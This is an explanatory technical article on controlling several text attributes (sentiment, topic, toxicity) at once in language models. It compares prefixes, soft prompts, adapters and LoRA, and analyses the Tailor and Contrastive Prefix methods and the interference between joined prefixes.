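# Controlling several attributes at once in one language model

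## What it means to control several attributes at once

Controllable text generation is the branch of natural language processing that tries to make a language model write text with chosen properties. Suppose a user wants a sentence about sports that is negative in tone and free of toxic language. Researchers call topic, sentiment and toxicity *aspects* of the text, and a single value of an aspect an *attribute*. The attributes requested here are sports, negative and non-toxic. Attributes of the same aspect normally exclude one another, since few sentences are both positive and negative. Attributes of different aspects can in principle occur together, and multi-aspect control is the attempt to combine the chosen ones in one text. Some aspects have an open-ended set of values. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*,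 also control tense and required keywords, and a keyword can be any word or name, such as "New York".

Each part of the sports request is fairly easy alone. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, steered a model with one small trained add-on at a time and got negative text 88.4% of the time, sports text 85.3% and non-toxic text 93.8%. When they asked for all three at once, using an existing method called Contrastive Prefix, sports came out at 90.3% and non-toxicity at 92.5%, but negative sentiment fell to 67.2%. The combined scores come from only 175 generated texts, so the five-point rise for sports may be little more than noise, but the 21-point drop in negative sentiment is too large to explain that way. Such a drop is called *attribute degeneration*.

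### How a prefix steers a frozen model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, write control as one extra condition $C$ in every factor:

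$$P(X \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, C)$$

Here $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before the $i$-th, and $C$ is the set of attributes we want. The practical problem is making the calculation depend on $C$ without retraining the model.

The preceding text already influences what a language model writes next. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, give the example of putting "Barack" in front, which makes "Obama" far more likely as the next word. A written instruction should work the same way, but in their early trials the language models GPT-2 and BART failed to follow task instructions in plain English, and only the much larger GPT-3 could. So Li and Liang looked for a context made of trained numbers instead of words.

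Earlier tokens influence later ones through attention. Every layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process a token, the head scores that token's query against the keys of the tokens available to it, uses the softmax function to convert the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Adding extra keys and values to this step can therefore imitate the effect of preceding text.

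A *prefix* is a set of such extra keys and values, and the attention layer with a prefix computes

$$H = \mathrm{Att}(Q, [P_K; K], [P_V; V])$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of the real text, $P_K$ and $P_V$ hold the trained vectors, and the semicolon means stacking one set on top of the other. Every attention layer gets its own $P_K$ and $P_V$. To train a prefix for "negative", one runs negative sentences through the model and adjusts the prefix, and nothing else, until the model gives those sentences a higher probability. Li and Liang found this unstable when they updated the prefix directly. They therefore produced it from a smaller matrix through a feed-forward network, and threw that network away once training had finished. With about 0.1% as many trained parameters as the model has, prefixes matched full fine-tuning at describing data tables with GPT-2, though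 they fell somewhat short of it at summarising news with BART.

He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, showed that the formula hides a weighted average. The softmax divides each exponentiated score by the sum of them all. Let $a$ be the part of that sum that comes from the text's own keys, and $b$ the part that comes from the prefix's keys. Splitting the sum gives, for each head,

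$$\text{output} = s\,h + (1-s)\,\Delta h, \qquad s = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

where $h$ is what the head would have produced without the prefix, and $\Delta h$ is what it would produce if it could attend to the prefix alone. If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 1, then the output is three quarters the model's own and one quarter offset. (He and colleagues write $\lambda$ for the prefix's share, so their $\lambda$ is $1-s$ here.) Both $s$ and $\Delta h$ vary with the query, so a prefix can weigh heavily on one token and hardly at all on the next. But $\Delta h$ is always a mixture of the same few trained values, whatever the rest of the text contains.

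The equation is exact. Within one head, the prefix shrinks all the text's attention weights by the same factor $s$ and leaves their proportions unchanged. But from the second layer upwards, "the model's own output" $h$ is computed from inputs that the prefix has already altered in lower layers, so it can differ from the output without a prefix. This matters for an old complaint that prefixes can only add a bias and can never change which words a model attends to. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, accept the complaint for shallow models but reject it for deep ones, where they measured large changes in the attention pattern.

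Wang and colleagues instead blame the weighted average of the prefix and the input. The two shares must sum to one, so a prefix that is long relative to the input overwhelms it, and a long input overwhelms the prefix. The second case is common in models that reason through thousands of tokens. By 2025 prefix-tuning had largely fallen out of use on large models. Wang and colleagues' redesign takes the trained part out of the softmax and adds it separately. In small-data tests over six settings, it beat ordinary prefix-tuning by 29.4 points on average and LoRA, the most widely used alternative, by 8.1, so ordinary prefixes trailed LoRA by about 21 points. Prefixes still matter for multi-aspect control because so many of its experiments, mostly from 2022 to 2024, used them, and because the weighted average lets researchers work out mathematically what happens when several are present.

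### Soft prompts, adapters and LoRA

A prefix is one kind of *control module*, meaning any small trained add-on that steers a model whose own weights stay fixed. Three other kinds recur in this literature, and they differ first in where they act. The parameter counts below come from Huang and colleagues, who trained one module per aspect on the large version of BART and its multilingual counterpart.

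| Module | Where it acts | What it changes there | Trained parameters per aspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | Input layer only | Puts trained vectors before the embedded text | 0.10 million |
| Prefix | Every attention layer | Puts trained keys and values before the text's own | 2.43 million |
| Adapter | Next to the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer | Adds the output of a small trained network | 2.33 million |
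| LoRA | Weight matrices inside the attention layers | Adds a trained low-rank matrix to the frozen one | 2.51 million |

The last three counts are close only because of the chosen settings. According to He and colleagues, in a model whose internal vectors have $d$ entries, a prefix of $l$ vectors adds $2ld$ parameters per attention layer, an adapter with an inner width of $r$ adds $2rd$, and a LoRA update of rank $r$ adds $4rd$, since it usually alters two matrices. Huang and colleagues used 33 prefix vectors, an adapter width of 19 and a LoRA rank of 17, which give similar totals. Only the soft prompt is inherently small. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) needed just 20,480 parameters for a five-vector prompt to an 11-billion-parameter model. They also found that soft prompts do worse than full fine-tuning on small models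 but match it at that largest size, so a soft prompt's poor results on BART may partly reflect the model's size.

An adapter takes a hidden vector $h$, reduces it to $r$ numbers, applies a non-linear function, expands the result to full size and adds it back to $h$. This is plain addition, with no shares that have to sum to one. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) also uses addition, but to the weights. It replaces a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin trained matrices whose product has rank $r$. On GPT-3 the trained part can be as little as 0.01% of the model. After training, one can add $BA$ into $W_0$, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before. Adapters always add some delay, which Hu and colleagues measured at 20 to 30% on GPT-2 when it handled one short text at a time. Prefixes and soft prompts use up part of the text length the model can handle.

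*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 382 methods by their formulas, draws the same main distinction. LoRA changes the model's existing weights, whereas adapters and prefixes add new parts to the network. This difference affects what a module can teach the model. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a small predictor trained on sequences of tosses from coins of every possible bias. No soft prompt could adapt it optimally to a world with only two kinds of coin, because a prompt can't change the updating rule fixed in pre-training, as training the weights can. Controlling sentiment and topic is probably less demanding, since the pre-training data already includes many gloomy sports reports and the module only has to make such text more likely.

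### Why the modules meet only at generation

Hardly anyone has a few thousand negative, non-toxic sports sentences from which a model could learn to write more. The standard datasets label one aspect each: IMDb has film reviews marked positive or negative, AGNews has news items sorted into world, sports, business and science/technology, and the Jigsaw collection has online comments marked for toxicity. Gu and colleagues drew 10,000 sentences from each. They had to produce eight combinations of two sentiments, four topics and one toxicity setting, with no examples labelled for any combination.

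The usual procedure, as Huang and colleagues describe it, is to train each module on its own dataset and combine the modules only when the model generates text. For the sports request, the "negative" module was trained on complaints about films and the "sports" module on news reports. Each has picked up some of its source's style along with the attribute, because nothing in the training separates the two. The modules were also never trained together, and the way they disturb one another when combined is called *mutual interference*.

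An advantage of separate training is that adding a fifth aspect requires only one new module, so the amount of training grows with the number of aspects rather than the number of combinations. Joint labels are sometimes available, however. The Yelp restaurant reviews that Huang and colleagues used are labelled for both sentiment and type of food, and software can label some aspects automatically, as theirs did for tense and keywords. They could therefore train modules together on doubly labelled sentences and compare the results with those of modules trained separately, which isn't possible for most combinations a user might want.

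### Three measurements

*Attribute relevance* is the share of generated texts that a classifier labels as having the wanted attribute. The percentages given above for the sports request measure this. Gu and colleagues used one trained classifier for sentiment, another for topic, and Google's Perspective API, an online service that scores toxicity. They then averaged the results for the three aspects. Non-toxicity tends to inflate that average because their sentiment and topic data contain little toxic language and they did not use openings designed to provoke any.

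*Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model, usually not the one that wrote the text, predicts that text, and it serves as a rough score of fluency. A perplexity of 30 means the scoring model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. *Distinctness* is the number of different words in the output divided by the total number of words, averaged with the same ratios for word pairs and word triples. It falls when a system repeats itself or produces much the same text whichever attributes the user selects.

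All three measures are automatic substitutes for human judgement and have their own weaknesses, but an evaluation needs at least these three. In Gu and colleagues' comparison, GeDi, a method that adjusts the model's word choices with a second, smaller language model, reached an average relevance of 81.4%, and the better version of Contrastive Prefix reached 81.3%. But GeDi's perplexity was 116.6 against 31.9, and its distinctness was 75.1 against 43.3. GeDi's text was more varied but much less predictable to the scoring model, so which method is better depends on what the text is for.

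### Where controls can be combined

Liang and colleagues divide control methods into those that act during training and those that act while the model generates text. The second group includes prompts, changes to the model's internal representations and changes to its word choices. For several attributes at once, it is more useful to classify methods by where they combine the separate controls, and there are four main places.

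One place to combine controls for several attributes is the model's parameters. Two LoRA updates to the same weight matrix have the same shape once each pair of thin matrices is multiplied out, so they can be added or averaged before the model processes any input. Another is an encoding space, where a trained encoder turns labelled sentences into points. A search looks for a point close to examples of every wanted attribute, and a small network turns that point into one prefix, so the model receives a single compromise instead of two competing modules.

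Controls can also be combined in the activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer while the model runs. A *steering vector* is a direction added to these activations, and several can be added at once. Prefixes placed end to end also combine here, inside each attention head, where they share the weight $1-s$. Finally, controls can be combined in the output probabilities. The model produces a distribution over next tokens, a classifier or a second language model for each attribute raises or lowers the candidates' probabilities, and the next token is chosen from the adjusted distribution. These methods can leave the model's internals untouched, but they must repeat the adjustment at every token.

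## Joining prefixes end to end and training them together

The simplest way to request two attributes is to place both control modules in front of the text, one after the other. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Tailor*, using soft prompts on the smallest version of GPT-2. They trained one prompt of 128 vectors on Yelp restaurant reviews for each of five attributes: positive, negative, Mexican food, American food and Asian food. Pairing each sentiment prompt with each food prompt gives six combinations. For each combination, the model wrote 100 continuations of each of 15 neutral openings, such as "Once upon a time".

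Used one at a time, the prompts reached an average attribute relevance of 93.8% for sentiment and 83.9% for food. Joined without further training, they reached 87.9% and 64.5%, or 76.20% on average. Full copies of GPT-2, each fine-tuned on one attribute and applied in turn, reached a lower average of 69.8%. Joining the prompts reduced relevance by 19 points for food but only 6 for sentiment, and raised perplexity from about 46 to about 55.

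The order of the prompts also mattered. With the "negative" prompt first and the "American food" prompt next to the text, 76.93% of the texts were negative and 59.87% were about American food. When Yang and colleagues swapped the prompts, 80.07% were negative and 56.47% were about American food. Each attribute scored about three points higher when its prompt was nearer the text, and the average of the two scores hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because the figures cover only one pair of attributes and, with 1,500 texts per order, each shift is only about two standard errors, near the limit of what chance could produce. Some effect of order is not very surprising, though, given how a soft prompt passes through the model.

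### Repairing the mismatch

During training, each prompt was the only one used with the text. It occupied positions 1 to 128, and its vectors attended only to one another, because a vector in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and to what comes before it. When two prompts are joined, the second prompt's vectors also attend to the first prompt, and they occupy positions 129 to 256, where GPT-2 adds different position information to them.

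Yang and colleagues undo both changes without training anything. To stop the prompts from attending to each other, they add a mask $M$ to the attention scores:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right), \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & i \text{ in the later prompt, } j \text{ in the earlier one} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An attention score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero. The text can still attend to both prompts. The method also renumbers the positions so that each prompt runs from 1 to 128 and the text starts at 129, as in training.

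Together these repairs raise the average from 76.20% to 78.82%. The whole gain is in food, which rises from 64.5% to 70.1%, while sentiment does not change. Renumbering alone gives 78.36% and the mask alone 77.77%, so each achieves most of the gain by itself, but only the combination removes the effect of order. With both in place, the negative and American food pair scores 79.07% and 60.73% whichever prompt comes first. This follows from the design, because when the prompts are equally long, the text has exactly the same keys and values available to it in either order.

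### A trained connector and invented labels

Neither repair teaches the prompts to work together. For that, Yang and colleagues use a *connector*, a further soft prompt of 128 vectors placed between the joined prompts and the text. Training it ought to require reviews labelled for both sentiment and food, and they wanted a method that could do without such labels. So they invented the missing one. Suppose a review carries only the label "Mexican food". A classifier trained on the sentiment data guesses that the review is positive. The model then receives the "Mexican food" prompt, the "positive" prompt, the connector and the review, and training adjusts the connector alone to maximise

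$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid S_u, S_v, C, x_{<t})$$

where $S_u$ and $S_v$ are the two finished prompts, $C$ is the connector and $x_t$ is the $t$-th token of the review. One connector serves all six pairs, and it adds 0.08% to the number of parameters in GPT-2.

With the connector, average relevance reaches 87.15% (93.0% for sentiment and 81.3% for food). Both scores are close to what the prompts achieve separately. Yang and colleagues also tried blending all the sentiment prompts in proportion to the classifier's confidence, instead of picking the most likely one, but this reached only 84.0%. One possible reason is that the model always receives unblended prompts when it generates text, so training on blends creates a new mismatch between training and use.

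A good part of the gain comes from the guessed labels. Adapters trained on the same labels scored 81.7%, against 69.1% without them. The food scores also need some caution, because the classifier that produced them had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 83.4. It can hardly distinguish a system that gets 81% right from one that gets 84%.

A second version of *Tailor* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a harder test, with sentiment taken from film reviews and topics from AGNews. Plain joining scored 55.8% on average and only 37.3% on topic, where random guessing among four topics would give 25%. The mask and renumbered positions, which need no training, raised the average to 63.4%. The connector reached 61.4%, losing its earlier lead over that method. The most likely explanation is that the classifiers' guesses were worse on this data. Nearly every restaurant review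 has both a cuisine and a mood, but a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews has to guess the mood of a news item that may have none. Since most attributes come from unrelated datasets, this result is probably a better guide to ordinary use than the 87% on Yelp.

Human ratings were also less favorable than the classifier scores. On a five-point scale for how well the text showed its attributes, Yang and colleagues' raters gave single prompts 3.04 on average and the connector 2.37. The scale measured the number and variety of attribute-related phrases, so a text that mentioned a burrito once could pass the classifier and still get a low mark. The connector scored higher than the adapters trained on guessed labels, which got 1.91.

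### Why order matters for soft prompts and not for prefixes

In the same year, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, also joined separately trained modules on GPT-2 and reported that the order of the modules made no difference. This finding may seem to contradict that of Yang and colleagues because they used soft prompts rather than prefixes.

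GPT-2 adds position information to a soft prompt's vectors and then processes them layer by layer like ordinary text. In every layer, the later prompt attends to the earlier one, but the earlier prompt can't attend to the later one. If an "American food" prompt follows a "negative" prompt, its keys and values in the upper layers therefore also depend on the "negative" prompt. Swapping the prompts reverses this dependence and changes the position information each prompt receives.

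A prefix's keys and values stay fixed once training ends, so one prefix cannot alter another's. They also bypass the input, where GPT-2 adds position information. For a text token with query $q$, a head with two prefixes $P_1$ and $P_2$ computes

$$\text{output}(q) = \frac{\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{text},\, P_1,\, P_2} e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}\; v_j}{\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{text},\, P_1,\, P_2} e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

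where $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the keys and values. A sum is the same in any order. The text starts after the same total number of prefix vectors either way, so its own positions don't change, and since this holds in every layer it holds for the model's output. Qian and colleagues present their result as an experimental finding, but on GPT-2 it could not have come out otherwise, apart from rounding errors and the luck of sampling.

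So there is no real dispute. The mask and renumbered positions in *Tailor* make soft prompts insensitive to order, as prefixes are from the start. Prefixes can still interfere with each other, because they compete for the same attention weight.

#### Rotary position encoding

The argument relies on how GPT-2 handles positions, and most current models handle them differently. Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 3, according to *KV Packet* (2026), all use rotary encoding. It adds nothing to the input. Instead, every attention layer rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. *EliteKV* (2025) gives the resulting score between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$:

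$$s = \sum_i q_{m,i}\, R\big((m-n)\theta_i\big)\, k_{n,i}^\top$$

Here $i$ indexes pairs of vector entries, $R$ is a two-dimensional rotation, and $\theta_i$ sets how fast the $i$-th pair rotates. The score depends on the distance $m-n$, so a key's position can now matter even inside an attention layer.

Whether the order of prefixes matters depends on the software. A model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache, and *KVBoost* (2026) explains that the cached keys have usually already been rotated. If trained prefix vectors go straight into such a cache, the software treats them as already rotated and leaves them unchanged. The vectors therefore stay fixed, as on GPT-2, and their order still makes no difference.

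The alternative is to store keys unrotated and rotate each one for its position in the joined sequence, as *KVLink* (2025) does for documents processed separately. The first prefix is then further from the text than the second, and swapping them changes both distances, so their order matters. One could prevent this by giving both prefixes the same position numbers, the rotary counterpart of the renumbering in *Tailor*. *SemPIC* (2026) gives the mathematics for moving a key from one position to another by rotation, and values need no adjustment.

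Even in the order-free arrangement, joining prefixes shifts the text's position. If each prefix has ten vectors and was trained with text starting at position 11, joining two moves the start of the text to position 21. The text's queries then rotate further while the prefix keys stay the same, so the angles between them differ from those in training. Starting the text at position 11 again would help, unlike swapping the prefixes.

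*Knowledge Packs* (2026) goes further and states that simply joining two separately built caches doesn't work under rotary encoding, since both start at position 0. That warning is about caches computed from real passages, whose keys carry the word positions of their own passage. A trained prefix has no word order to confuse, and there is direct evidence that joining can work. In *Cartridges* (2025), Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues trained sets of keys and values on Llama models, using what they call a simplified version of prefix-tuning. Each set stood in for a long document, and the model could answer questions across documents when two separately trained sets were joined. They did not try to control style or topic, so the claim that attribute prefixes remain order-free on such models rests on the arithmetic above.

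### Training prefixes against one another

Qian and colleagues' main contribution is their method of training the prefixes. Ordinary training does not separate an attribute from the style of the training text, so a "negative" and a "positive" prefix trained on film reviews may end up largely alike.

Their remedy is to train all the prefixes of an aspect at once and add a *discriminative loss*, $\mathcal{L}_d$, which penalises a prefix for making other attributes' sentences likely. For a sentence $x$ with the label $y$, the full loss is

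$$\mathcal{L}_{sup} = \omega_1 \mathcal{L}_{LM} + \omega_2 \mathcal{L}_d$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{LM} = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, y), \qquad \mathcal{L}_d = -\log \frac{p(y)\,p(x \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,p(x \mid y')}$$

where $p(x \mid y)$ is the probability that the frozen model gives the sentence when it has prefix $y$, and the sum runs over all attributes of the aspect. Qian and colleagues treat the attributes as equally common, so $p(y)$ cancels. The fraction is then the probability, by Bayes' rule, that $y$ is the right label, if we judge only by how likely each prefix makes the sentence. The weights were 0.8 for $\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ and 0.2 for $\mathcal{L}_d$.

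Suppose a negative review has a log-probability of −100 with the "negative" prefix and −101 with the "positive" one. The fraction is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73, and $\mathcal{L}_d$ is 0.31. If training lowers the log-probability with the "positive" prefix to −105, the fraction rises to 0.993 and $\mathcal{L}_d$ falls nearly to zero. $\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ doesn't change, because for this review it depends only on the "negative" prefix. The discriminative loss therefore trains the "positive" prefix to make negative reviews less likely, which $\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ alone would not do.

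Adding $\mathcal{L}_d$ improved control of single aspects, by a lot in some cases and a little in others. Qian and colleagues used the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 and prefixes of ten vectors per layer. Relevance rose from 56.5% to 90.3% on the 14 categories of DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, from 85.5% to 91.6% on the four AGNews topics, and from 65.1% to 79.9% for negative sentiment. The share of toxic continuations after deliberately difficult openings fell from 51.7% to 21.7%. One would expect the loss to help most with avoiding an attribute, because a non-toxic prefix is ordinarily trained only on acceptable text.

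The sum in $\mathcal{L}_d$ adds computation because the model has to process every training sentence once with each prefix of the aspect, which means 14 times for DBPedia. Yang and colleagues also object that the method needs data for opposing attributes at the same time, so it cannot train a prefix for an attribute that has no labelled counterpart.

### Guessing the unlabelled aspect

The discriminative loss compares attributes within one aspect, so it does not train a sentiment prefix to work alongside a topic prefix. Qian and colleagues therefore tested two procedures for controlling two aspects, using sentiment labels from Amazon product reviews and topic labels from DBPedia. In the simpler one, they trained the two sets of prefixes separately, each with $\mathcal{L}_d$, and joined one prefix from each set when generating text. In the other, they trained both sets jointly, treating each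 sentence as labelled for only one of the two aspects.

An Amazon review has a known sentiment and an unknown topic, and a DBPedia entry the reverse. The unknown attribute becomes a *latent variable*, a quantity that the training procedure has to infer. An encoder, made from a pre-trained GPT-2 and one additional layer, turns the sentence into a vector and compares that vector with every prefix. The closer a prefix, the more probable its attribute:

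$$q(z \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(-\lVert \mathrm{Enc}(x) - H_\theta \rVert_2\big)$$

where $H_\theta$ holds the prefixes and $z$ consists of one choice for the labelled aspect and one for the unlabelled aspect. The selected prefixes then help the frozen model reproduce the sentence. If a negative review of an album becomes easier to reproduce with the "album" prefix present, then that prefix learns from an example in which it appears together with a complaint. Such examples are exactly what separate training lacks.

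The encoder needs some supervision, or its categories could drift away from the intended ones. The known label provides it through a third loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \omega_1 \mathcal{L}_{LM} + \omega_2 \mathcal{L}_d + \omega_3 \mathcal{L}_{enc}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{enc} = -\log q(z_{sup} = y \mid x)$$

where $z_{sup}$ is the choice for the labelled aspect. Qian and colleagues started from prefixes already trained for single aspects. They trained only the encoder for 80,000 steps, then everything except the frozen model for another 80,000, with weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4. They also kept only the likeliest attribute for each aspect. The idea is close to the invented labels in *Tailor*, but there a finished classifier makes the guesses, and the prompts stay fixed while a connector adapts to them. Here the guesses and the prefixes develop together.

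The table gives Qian and colleagues' results for 20 neutral openings, continued 45 times each. Sentiment and topic are attribute relevance in per cent.

| Method | Perplexity (negative) | Sentiment | Topic | Perplexity (positive) | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without control | 14.06 | 58.5 | 7.2 | 14.06 | 41.5 | 7.2 |
| GPT-2 with a written instruction | 18.28 | 75.1 | 44.1 | 18.29 | 66.7 | 43.6 |
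| Separate training, then joining | 18.17 | 66.0 | 64.9 | 16.79 | 81.8 | 71.2 |
| Joint training | 41.25 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 38.45 | 88.9 | 73.1 |
| Joint training without $\mathcal{L}_d$ | 33.84 | 61.0 | 38.1 | 28.13 | 81.0 | 45.3 |
| Joint training without $\mathcal{L}_{enc}$ | 78.03 | 78.2 | 86.1 | 61.35 | 90.7 | 86.5 |

Joining separately trained prefixes controls topic fairly well but does little for negative sentiment. The negative sentiment score is 66.0%, only 7.5 points above GPT-2 with no control and lower than with a plain one-sentence instruction. Training the prefixes together corrects most of this weakness. It adds 15 points for negative sentiment and 12 for the topic paired with it, but only 7 for positive sentiment and 2 for its paired topic.

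Perplexity also more than doubles, from about 18 to 41 for negative text and from 17 to 38 for positive. Qian and colleagues consider this tolerable, and their single-aspect results give that view some support. On the same openings, a DBPedia topic prefix used alone already had a perplexity of 35.4, with 90.3% relevance. Joining it to a sentiment prefix lowered perplexity to about 18, but relevance fell to between 65% and 71%. The joined prefixes may therefore look fluent partly because they steer less strongly, leaving the text closer to what GPT-2 would have written without them. If so, most of the rise in perplexity under joint training comes from restoring topic control.

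The ablations, which each remove one part of the loss, complicate the case for joint training. Without $\mathcal{L}_d$, topic relevance drops to 38.1% and 45.3%, far below that of prefixes trained separately with $\mathcal{L}_d$ and then joined. Training the prefixes of one aspect against one another therefore contributes more here than training the aspects together. Removing $\mathcal{L}_{enc}$ raises topic relevance to 86% and changes sentiment by 3 points or less, but perplexity reaches 78 and 61. Leaving the encoder unsupervised apparently allows stronger topic control but makes the text much less fluent. No version in the table is best on both control and perplexity.

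Gu and colleagues compared the two versions of Contrastive Prefix on other datasets, and joint training again gave better control. Average relevance was 4 points higher than with joined prefixes, with gains of 7 points for sentiment, 5 for topic and almost nothing for non-toxicity. But this time perplexity fell, from 54.6 with joined prefixes to 31.9 with joint training. The moderate gain in control has therefore held up in a second laboratory, while the doubling of perplexity seems specific to the combination of Amazon reviews and encyclopedia entries, or to the settings used for it.

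### What a new aspect costs

Someone who has trained modules for sentiment and topic may later want to control tense. Separate training then requires only one new module, which takes an amount of compute $C$, but joint training has to start over because the old modules must learn to work with the new one. If a joint run takes $C$ for each aspect it includes, starting with two aspects and adding three more, one at a time, takes $(2+3+4+5)C = 14C$, compared with $5C$ for separate training.

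On a single graphics card, Huang and colleagues took 6.42 hours to go from two aspects to three with plain prefixes, and 30.13 hours with Gu and colleagues' jointly trained method. This comparison exaggerates how much time joint training adds in general, because Gu and colleagues' method also trains an encoder and a large network that produces prefixes, about 866 million parameters by Huang and colleagues' count. Their method also achieved higher average relevance over the three aspects, 58.5% against 41.3% for plain prefixes. Huang and colleagues' own method, Prompt Gating, tries to avoid the trade-off between training time and relevance by training modules separately and limiting how strongly each one can act.

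Contrastive prefixes fall between these extremes. If the prefixes are only joined end to end, a new aspect needs only its own training run. Adding an attribute to an existing aspect also means retraining that aspect's other prefixes. A fifteenth DBPedia category, for example, would add a term to the sum in $\mathcal{L}_d$ for every existing topic prefix. The jointly trained version must repeat its long training run in either case.

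Yang and colleagues make the stronger criticism that the method trains a new, longer prompt for every combination of attributes, which would mean 28 prompts for two sentiments and 14 topics. This doesn't fit well with Qian and colleagues' description. Their latent variable selects one prefix per aspect, and they initialise the prefixes from the single-aspect ones, which suggests 16 prefixes that the combinations share. A *Tailor* connector takes less compute to train because it leaves every prompt unchanged, but Yang and colleagues designed and tested it for two prompts at a time and left larger combinations to future work.

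Recent work on cached documents suggests that training modules together may matter more as their number grows. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) notes that Eyuboglu and colleagues demonstrated joining caches without training them together only on pairs. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) reports a test with 20 trained caches, each holding one patient's medical record, and multiple-choice questions with five options. With caches trained separately, the model scored 73.6% when only the relevant cache was loaded, but 26.0% with all 20 loaded, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. After training in which one example in four involved all 20 caches at once, the model scored 77.8% with all of them loaded.

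These caches store facts, and a model has to find the right one among them, whereas attribute prefixes should all act on the same sentence, so the percentages don't carry over. For anyone planning to add aspects, the more useful result is that caches trained in groups of ten scored 78.9% singly but only 56.4% when all 20 were present. Joint training on a smaller set only partly prevented the drop in score, and preventing it fully required training with as many modules as the model would later use together.

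## Why joined prefixes interfere, and how gates limit it

The gap between modules trained apart and modules trained together can itself serve as a measure of mutual interference, and Huang and colleagues define it that way. Take two control modules, one per aspect, and train two versions of the pair. In one version, each module learns alone from sentences labelled for its own aspect. In the other, both learn together from sentences labelled for both aspects. Then run the same input through the model with each version and compare what comes out of a layer:

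$$\mathrm{MI} \approx \big\lVert \mathbf{H}(x, \hat\phi_1, \hat\phi_2) - \mathbf{H}(x, \tilde\phi_1, \tilde\phi_2) \big\rVert$$

Here $\mathbf{H}$ is the layer's output, $\hat\phi$ marks the separately trained modules, $\tilde\phi$ marks the jointly trained ones, and the double bars give the length of the difference. The jointly trained pair is the reference because modules trained together should interfere with each other as little as possible.

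This definition has two drawbacks. It needs sentences labelled for both aspects, so researchers can measure interference only where they could have avoided it by training the modules together. It also counts harmless differences. Two joint training runs with different random starting points would probably produce equally good text with a nonzero distance between their hidden states.

### Two prefixes in one attention head

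Part of the interference comes from how attention weights are normalized. Suppose that, for one token, the exponentiated scores add up to 6 for the text's own keys and to 4 for the keys of each prefix. A "negative" prefix then gets 4/10 of the attention when used alone, but 4/14 when joined with a "sports" prefix.

| Prefixes present | Text's share | Share of each prefix |
|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 40% |
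| Two | 43% | 29% |
| Four | 27% | 18% |

Training fitted each prefix's values to a 40% share of attention, but adding a second prefix reduces that share to 29%. The text's share also falls, so the model relies less on what it has written so far.

In symbols, let $s_1$ and $t_1$ be the shares of the text and the first prefix when that prefix is alone, and let $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the shares of the text and the two prefixes when both are present. With $\bar h$ for the head's own output and $\Delta h_i$ for what it would produce from prefix $i$ alone, the outputs are

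$$\hat h_1 = s_1 \bar h + t_1 \Delta h_1, \qquad \hat h_{12} = \gamma \bar h + \alpha \Delta h_1 + \beta \Delta h_2$$

and always $\alpha < t_1$, $\beta < t_2$ and $\gamma < s_1, s_2$.

### The lower bound, line by line

Huang and colleagues use these two equations to argue that the interference between separately trained prefixes can never be zero. Let $\tilde h$ be the output with the jointly trained pair. Their derivation starts from the definition:

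$$\mathrm{MI} = \lVert \tilde h - \hat h_{12} \rVert \;\ge\; \lVert \tilde h - \gamma \bar h \rVert - \lVert \alpha \Delta h_1 + \beta \Delta h_2 \rVert$$

This is correct, since subtracting a vector can shorten another by at most its own length. Next comes an assumption:

$$\lVert \tilde h - \bar h \rVert > \lVert \hat h_1 - \bar h \rVert + \lVert \hat h_2 - \bar h \rVert$$

In words, the jointly trained pair moves the output further from the model's own than the two single prefixes do in total. The justification is that two modules interact, so their joint intervention should be larger than the sum of the separate ones. From this Huang and colleagues derive

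$$\mathrm{MI} > \lVert \hat h_1 - \gamma \bar h \rVert + \lVert \hat h_2 - \gamma \bar h \rVert - \lVert \alpha \Delta h_1 + \beta \Delta h_2 \rVert$$

which doesn't follow. The assumption is about distances from $\bar h$, and this line needs the same inequality for distances from $\gamma \bar h$, a different point.

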